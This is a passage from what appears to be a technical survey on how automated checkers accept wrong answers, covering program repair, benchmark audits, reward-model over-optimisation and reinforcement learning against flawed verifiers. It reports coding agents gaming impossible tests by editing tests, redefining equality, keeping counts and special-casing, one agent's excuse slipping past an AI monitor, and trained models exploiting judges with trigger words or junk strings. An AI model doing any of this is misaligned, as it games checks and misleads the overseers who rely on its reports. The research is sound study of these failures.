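The largest space contained correct patches for five more bugs than the baseline, but Prophet's first passing patch was correct for nine fewer. Part of the loss occurred because the space was more than ten times as large and searches often timed out. The middle column isolates the effect of false positives. There, Prophet considered the same 200 suspect statements as in the baseline but could also use "greater than" and "less than" in its conditions. As many bugs had a correct patch available as in the baseline, and none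 of those searches timed out. Prophet still correctly repaired four fewer bugs, because four times as many patches passed and more wrong ones came before the correct one.

This is worse than the ceiling on repeated sampling, where extra attempts stop raising the success rate but don't lower it. Here the larger budget went into new kinds of candidate, most of which were wrong.

The PHP interpreter had 8,471 tests, and no other program had more than 773. In the baseline space, 1 in 16 of Prophet's passing patches for PHP was correct, against about 1 in 370 for the other programs. Long and Rinard attribute the gap to PHP's stronger tests, though the programs differ in other ways too. Even with PHP's tests, ten to a hundred wrong patches passed for each correct one on several bugs.

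Prophet did better than these odds suggest because of the order in which it tried patches. Long and Rinard imagined a developer who reads up to ten passing patches per bug and stops at the first correct one. This developer reads 84 patches and fixes 16 bugs in Prophet's order, compared with about 125 patches and 12 or 13 bugs in random order. Past human repairs contain information that the test suite lacks about which patches are likely to be correct, and using it raises the share of correct candidates before the tests run.

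### Coding agents that can read the tests

Today's coding agents are language models that can open files, run commands and edit code until they judge the job done. They write far better patches than GenProg did. They can also read the tests, work out what each one checks, and sometimes change the test files.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents pass tests that no correct program can pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench problem reports, and 103 hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded altered tests that the real fix or an empty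 patch could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version.

Agents had instructions to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Any pass therefore violated the instructions. Agents could read and edit the test files and had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure.

GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off competition problems, which involve a single short function, it passed only 2.9%. Across all the models, more capable ones tended to cheat more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

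- *Editing the tests.* Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's condition and added a comment arguing that the original made no sense.
- *Redefining equality.* GPT-5 replaced an error code with an object that counts as equal to any text, so that it matched two different expected values at once.
- *Keeping a count.* A function records how often it has run and gives a different answer the second time.
- *Special-casing.* The code recognises the exact input that a test uses and returns the answer that the test expects.

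On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods.

These percentages measure cheating on impossible tasks, so they don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Honest work can't pass an impossible task, so every candidate that passes is wrong by design. On a normal task, an agent that can solve the problem has no need to cheat. A cheating rate of 54% shows what may happen when an agent gets stuck, and how often it gets stuck depends on the agent and the work. Surprisingly, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on the impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated task quite well even to cheat on it.

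Clearer instructions helped most on the conflicting competition problems, where GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the run by submitting a message that flagged the task for a human worked better there. This option lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, and slightly reduced performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

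Letting the models submit several times with feedback, instead of once, raised their average pass rate on genuine SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to read records of the agents' work and flag cheating. The models caught 86–89% of cases on the competition problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one missed case, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the program to prefer it. The agent followed the test and described this as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

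### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

In ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks, the model never sees the tests that grade it, which rules out most of these tricks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked how good the passing patches are under those conditions. It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed, written by five models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

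The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They did not know which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%.

After this correction, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. METR's averages imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

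Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so they are false positives for anyone who wants working software. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so they are false positives only if the goal is a patch fit to merge. This distinction matters when interpreting progress on the benchmark. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Maintainers rejected many of the extra passing patches for quality alone.

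The comparison was somewhat artificial. Agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to a reviewer. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR does not claim the models were incapable of better work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. All five models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

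### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A test suite can also reject correct repairs. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems and keep 500 with fair tests. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

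The first was false negatives. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

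These faults affect about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement.

The second reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The problems come from public projects that many AI developers use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. A remembered patch may be correct, and the tests are then right to accept it,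 but this doesn't show that the model could repair an unfamiliar program equally well.

METR found far fewer false negatives than OpenAI. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them. Differences in method can explain part of the gap. OpenAI looked for faults in the tests themselves, and it chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be more common. METR's maintainers reviewed a small sample and judged particular patches by a standard that a third of merged human patches did not meet.

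OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were again too strict and some tasks again left out requirements, but other tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named this last fault most often in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%. Because the benchmark had both false positives and false negatives, making its tests stricter in general would reduce the false positives but increase the false negatives.

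### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that judges patches by whether a project's maintainers would merge them. For the first version, described in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than twenty open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote criteria for merging a patch, including correctness, the quality of its tests, style, and whether it changes only what it should. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines tests held back from the agent with the maintainers' written criteria.

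Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and stricter criteria. A patch that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted score. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. Patches that clear every blocking criterion can still lose points, so 49.1% is the minimum share of its patches that cleared them all, not the share that were fit to merge.

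Some models did much worse than others on the new version. Cognition's own SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, less than five points behind Opus 5.5, but only 23.9% on version 2.0. We can't tell from these results alone whether the version 1.1 scores overstated what some models could do or the larger tasks separate models better.

Maintainers write FrontierCode's grading criteria in advance and do not review each patch. Grading therefore takes little enough work to repeat, but this also makes FrontierCode another automatic checker. A developer who tuned an agent against its scores for long enough could find its errors too.

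### Three routes to a false pass

A wrong patch can get past a test suite by accident, by overfitting or by deliberate evasion, and the remedies differ.

In an *accident*, the generator makes an ordinary mistake that no test covers. Most of the wrong patches in METR's study were probably accidents, because the models could not see the tests.

*Overfitting* happens when a generator uses test results to adjust its code until the code passes those particular tests. GenProg's deletions are the clearest example. GenProg received only the number of tests that passed, with no information about what the tests were for, and that was enough for it to keep a patch that removed whatever the failing test used.

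*Deliberate evasion* means tampering with the check itself, or writing code to satisfy a test while knowing that the behaviour is wrong. The agents that edited tests or redefined equality in ImpossibleBench did this. The finished patch does not always show whether the evasion was deliberate. GenProg's random changes produced a program that exits with a success code, but an agent could write the same code on purpose. Special-casing can likewise be planned or result from many rounds of trial and error, and training a model on test results may encourage either.

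| Remedy | Accident | Overfitting | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Helps only if they cover more cases | Helps if no results go back to the search | Helps a great deal |
| Read-only tests | No effect | No effect | Stops edits to the tests, but not the other methods |
| Human review | Helps | Helps | Helps if the reviewer reads the code closely |

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating in ImpossibleBench to near zero. The few remaining passes mostly came from code written to handle a range of possible tests. But the agents also solved fewer genuine tasks, since tests often contain information about what the software should do. Making the tests read-only restored performance on genuine tasks and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. It did little to stop agents from special-casing or redefining equality.

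A programmer can combine the two by letting the agent read some tests and holding out others, whose results never go back to the agent. The checker also has to run where the patch cannot affect it. In the PHP case, nobody had altered a test file, but a patch could still decide the verdict because the program being repaired also ran the tests.

Human review can catch all three kinds of false pass, but only if the reviewers look for errors. An earlier study asked developers to work with some of GenProg's patches and answer questions about maintaining the code. They answered as accurately as with human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that the patches were wrong and that there is no sign any of the developers noticed.

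## Training and selecting against a learned scorer

Unit tests suit code because a programmer can state in advance what the output should be, but nobody can write such tests for whether a summary is clear or a reply is helpful. Developers instead show people pairs of responses, ask which one they prefer, and train a model to predict their choices. This *reward model* is a checker that can score any response. Developers can then search against it by sampling many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by using reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more common.

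### The optimizer's curse

Suppose again that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, now each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A random response has an expected quality of 0. The highest-scoring response among 100 has an expected quality of about 1.8 and an expected error of about 1.8. The highest-scoring response among 10,000 has about 2.7 of each. The longer search finds a better response on average, but half of the expected gain in score is error.

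James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 article on decision analysis. A manager who estimates the value of many projects and funds the one with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move less reliable estimates further.

In the example above, this means halving every score, which leaves the same response ranked first. The order can change when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one response scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and another scores 4 with an error variance of 3. Their expected qualities are 2.4 and 1.0, so the response with the lower score is the better choice. Reward models tend to be less reliable on responses unlike those in their training data, and the score alone does not show this.

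### When a few errors are very large

The normal distribution has *light tails*, which means that very large values almost never occur. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, they are still rare but far more common. The table repeats the example with errors from a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom.

| Candidates | Quality of the top scorer, normal errors | Quality of the top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
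|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the longer search returns a response that is barely better than a random one, although its score is typically around 85.

A response can score 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If errors are normal, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, so a high score is good evidence of high quality. With the heavy-tailed errors, the second is about 36,000 times as likely as the first.

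Heavy-tailed errors also defeat a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. Developers usually measure drift by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the starting model to produce a response, averaged over the trained model's responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any score while being no better than the starting model. If they are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best model reach any level of true quality.

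To see how, take a response that scores higher than all but one in a trillion of the starting model's responses. With the heavy-tailed errors above, its score is about 700,000. Suppose training makes the model give responses like this once in every thousand, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average score rises by about 700, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. With normal errors, a response this rare would score about 10, and the same change would add 0.01 to the average.

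Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that this may not last, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Choosing from more candidates with a learned scorer can lower quality. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and trained a model to score solutions to them. They then generated many solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. With a six-billion-parameter scorer, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then fell. They suggested that a larger search finds wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly.

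Letting several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. This probably helps because wrong solutions that the judge scores highly often give different answers.

Plotting the whole rise and fall takes a great many quality judgements, and people are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a model in place of the people:

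1. They took a reward model with six billion parameters, called it the *gold* model, and defined its score as true quality.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the one it scored higher.
3. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels.
4. They searched for responses that the proxy scored highly, and had the gold model score the results.

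The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, with *d* as the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10 for 60,000. The best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. In reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and reaches zero at about seven times the KL divergence at the peak.

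Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the search but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

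Independent normal errors alone could not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection favours responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then favour answers that are far too long. The study's design treats the gold model's scores as correct, so it leaves out the errors that arise when human labels differ from what people really want.

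Developers can also train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits this method, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a search go. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they sampled 8,192 responses per prompt. In their mathematical model, the gain in quality cannot exceed

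*σ*√(2 · min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*qM*)))

where *σ* is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *q* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, the data sets the limit and further drift cannot raise it. The limit also grows very slowly. Ignoring *q*, doubling it takes about the fourth power of the data, for example a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand.

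The experimental results were consistent with slow growth. As *M* increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score for the smallest proxy closely followed √(log *M*) (*R*² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (*R*² = 0.990), so the exact form remains uncertain. Growth in proportion to *M* fitted badly (*R*² = 0.571).

### How training finds a false positive and repeats it

Reinforcement learning can also use a checker that only accepts or rejects, by treating the verdicts as scores of 1 and 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is now a standard way to train models on mathematics and code. A common version works like this:

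1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. The checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
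5. The process starts again with new questions.

If one response in a group of four passes, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6, whether or not the passing response is correct. A false positive therefore becomes more likely, so it appears in more groups and gets more reinforcement. A trick that works on any question can spread especially fast, because every question can reinforce it. Once all four responses pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if all four are wrong.

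Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs, the checker also accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report the final accuracies.

| What the checker wrongly accepts | Sums right after training |
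|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% |
| Any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

In the "Certainly" case, the model began its responses with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Its accuracy stopped improving because the checker now accepted almost everything. In the "python" case, the model wrote computer code that it could not run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637. The code always earned a reward, while ordinary working earned one only when the answer was right, so training made ordinary working rarer.

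Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token phrases as triggers. For each, they measured how often it appeared before training and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while those associated with right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually died out.

A lower false positive rate did not always mean less harm. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy levelled off. When it allowed that distance in only one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, probably because training now pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

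### A task with an exactly known true reward

Arithmetic has an exact checker for the answer, but few tasks have one for the reasons behind an answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the reasons can be checked exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These facts can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts determine each decision. The model has to explain a decision by citing those facts. Its true reward is high if it cites the facts that matter and leaves out the rest.

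They trained a four-billion-parameter model against several flawed checkers, while the exact checker scored every response without influencing the training. One flawed checker rewarded explanations whose facts were *sufficient*, meaning the decision would stay the same whatever the other facts were. Adding irrelevant facts never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so this checker cannot detect padding. By the end of training, its score was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight facts when only three mattered.

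| Checker used in training | True reward after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| AI judge that identifies the cited facts | 0.865 |
| Misreads each fact's citation 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Rewards sufficient facts | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Misreads each fact's citation 30% of the time | 0.641 |

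The checker that looked only at the decision accepted nearly everything from the start, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Heavy random error did as much damage as the sufficiency checker, but the noisy checker scored the final model too low, while the sufficiency checker showed near-perfect success.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten more runs with other software and settings. Each time, the model did worse than one trained on the exact reward. The difference was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the gap, and none held up. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

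### Empty answers and overwhelmed judges

Nobody planted the errors in the next two cases. Gupta and Joshi's review describes an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, who trained a model on mathematics problems with an AI judge that accepted or rejected each answer. In 5 of 10 runs, training collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. The model settled on them within about 170 steps. The review also describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge also accepted.

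*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated phone tasks for AI agents, such as finding the contact the user has the most appointments with. A checker compares the agent's actions with a reference solution and uses an AI judge to assess the text of messages. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to put increasingly complicated code-like strings into its final message. These overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the messages even though they contained no useful information. Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a check on message style. They do not report how often it had occurred.

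The checker also had a precision of 99% when compared with human labels on 450 runs by agents using various models. That is a good reason to trust it for grading similar agents, but further training against it could still find inputs that fool it.

### Why training survives random errors

Other experiments suggest that flawed checkers do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and reversed some of the test results. With up to 20% reversed, the average result late in training was within one percentage point of training with correct results, though the uncertainty range at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30% reversed, the average was about two points worse.

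Random errors are tolerable because they give no wrong answer a lasting advantage. A wrong answer that passes by luck is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the next time. With *t* and *f* as in the precision formula, a right answer earns an average reward of *t* and a wrong one earns *f*, so training on average favours right answers as long as *t* is greater than *f*.

Training therefore depends on the difference between *t* and *f*, while precision depends on their ratio and on how common right answers are. Suppose a checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, so that it accepts 80% of right candidates (*t* = 0.8) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2). If 1% of candidates are right, only about 4% of accepted candidates are right. The first accepted candidate will nearly always be wrong, but a model can still learn from thousands of such verdicts.

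Real training fits this account only roughly. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%, although right answers still received higher rewards than wrong ones on average.

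Plesner and colleagues also used an unusually mild kind of error in their main experiment. They reversed the results for all responses to a question together, so the training signal from each group of responses was either right or exactly backwards. If a share *p* of groups is reversed, the average signal keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*p*. Reversing 10% of responses individually instead lowered the best result from 0.900 to 0.864.

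They then replaced the tests with AI judges, running the experiment once with each judge. The best result was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They state that their experiments with artificial errors do not cover a checker's persistent blind spots.

The studies disagree less once we separate random errors from systematic ones. Systematic errors, unlike random ones, depend on the content of the response, so the generator may learn to produce whatever triggers them. If all errors are random, the adversarial false-acceptance rate equals the ordinary rate, *f*, but with systematic errors it can be far higher.

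A systematic error does this kind of damage only if the generator can find it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhang that used incomplete tests for short Python exercises. Training against the tests raised the reward, but accuracy on a held-out check did not change, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. The model had apparently found no error it could exploit across exercises. A more capable model might find one, so an error that is harmless when training one generator can still do damage when training another.

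Systematic false negatives usually do less harm, because the model learns to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues had a checker reject every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, though later than with a correct checker. But a model can't learn to answer a category of questions from a checker that rejects every answer to them.

All of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

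### Stopping early and limiting drift

Quality often rises before it falls, so an obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. Finding the peak requires a held-out check, such as periodic human ratings of sampled responses. The formula of Aouad and colleagues can help with planning. It implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only slightly more drift.

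Stopping training early limits the damage, but the model also misses whatever it could have learned with a better checker. Stopping early doesn't help much when a trick that fools the checker spreads quickly. In one of the arithmetic experiments, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising drift had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A model trained without a penalty can often make up for random errors by training longer, but Gupta and Joshi explain that training can settle at a lower accuracy when a penalty is added. The heavy-tailed case is the most worrying, because a model can then raise its score enormously while hardly drifting.

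### Using a stronger judge

A better judge helps, but its accuracy on a fixed set of responses only roughly predicts how much. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before. But xVerify, a judge far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers, improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more than the checker did. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a judge made it more accurate on fixed answers but also easier to exploit in training.

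Large models can also be unreliable judges. Zhao and colleagues tested judges with meaningless responses, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B (70 billion parameters) accepted 81% of them and Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion) accepted 67%, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%.

 

In training, it matters more whether the judge ranks responses correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this before training by counting how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The checker that looked only at the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency checker did so 21% of the time. The AI judge did so 9% of the time and tended to score explanations slightly too low, and training against it did no measurable harm. At equal rates of misranking, checkers that scored too high did more damage than those that scored too low. This test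 needs pairs of responses whose correct order is known, which are easy to get in an artificial task and hard to get in most others.

### Repairing the checker

Developers can look for a checker's errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) used fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds a program many odd inputs to find failures. Ray wrote simple checkers with deliberate bugs, including one for mathematics that accepted a response if the first number in it was right. This checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers Ray generated. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers cut it to zero.

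A random search using only the buggy checker's verdicts found a false positive within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. These were toy checkers, though, and Ray trained no language model against them. A checker that made no errors on his test cases could still make errors on inputs that a trained model would find.

Repairs during training can deal with those inputs as they appear, as the style check in Gaia2 did. After the collapses onto empty answers, Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on inputs that had fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and that this prevented all eight collapses across two sets of problems. A new search against the repaired judges still found inputs that they wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time.

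For reward models, the equivalent is to collect new human comparisons on the model's latest responses and retrain the scorer. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this *k* times at equal intervals adds *βd* ln *k* to the final gold score, if *α* and *β* stay the same and the distances are additive, but they did not test this. The formula implies diminishing returns, since going from one round to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred.

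A developer with an expensive but exact checker can use it for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus. Preventing the "python" type of collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

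## Mathematical constructions and computer-checked proofs

Mathematical checkers make far fewer errors than reward models do. A short program can confirm that a set of points has some geometric property, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal argument. Long searches have still found errors in these checkers, mostly where the check was an approximation or where other software handled the proof or reported the result.

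### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, looks for mathematical objects that are as large, small or evenly spaced as possible. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 problems. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a scoring program and a simple starting program.
2. A language model rewrites some of the best programs so far.
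3. The scoring program runs each new version and gives it a score.
4. The versions with the highest scores become the starting point for the next round.

In the usual mode, each evolved program runs a search. It has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidate objects, so the search is much larger than one would estimate from the number of programs.

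With this much searching, AlphaEvolve often found gaps in the scoring. In one problem, the score depended on an integral, which the scoring program could only approximate. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that made the approximation fail and produced impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which make the approximation much harder to exploit. That restriction worked well on similar problems.

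Another problem was to find the fewest triangles that a network of points and lines can have for a given number of lines. Each network AlphaEvolve proposed became a point on a chart. The scoring program joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the true boundary bulges upwards in places, so a straight line can pass below it, through combinations of lines and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve chose its points to exploit this. Georgiev and colleagues noticed because the area was smaller than the known minimum, a comparison they could not have made on an unsolved problem. They replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds for every network, and the search then approached the correct curve.

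### The polygon problem

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, who worked on the AlphaEvolve study, explains in *math discovery at scale* that the team's first scoring program accepted distances that were only nearly equal.

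That fails because the program can accept a triangle with slightly blunted corners as a counterexample. Suppose the triangle's longest side is 1 and each corner is replaced with four vertices, all within a ten-millionth of each other. The distances from any vertex to the four vertices at another corner then differ by at most a ten-millionth, so the polygon passes if the program tolerates differences of a millionth.

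The repaired program penalized polygons with crowded vertices. It rescaled each polygon so that its greatest width was 1. For each vertex, it found the four most similar distances and took the largest ratio between any of them and their mean, which is 1 when all four are equal. It then divided this ratio by the square of the polygon's shortest side. The blunted triangle has a ratio of almost exactly 1, but its shortest side is a ten-millionth, so its penalty is 100 trillion. A polygon with a shortest side of 0.1 has a penalty of only about 100, even if its distances are a few percent off.

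After the repair, AlphaEvolve found polygons of a known kind, in which every vertex is equally far from three others. It found none in which every vertex is equally far from four others. This is weak evidence that no such polygon exists, since a search can also fail because the polygon is hard to find.

### When language models did the scoring

Georgiev and colleagues also tried a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played three guards. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about a certain door. AlphaEvolve had to write questions that would lead to a $110 prize. It soon found questions that would guarantee the prize if the guards followed their rules, but they earned only $83 on average because the models playing the guards made mistakes.

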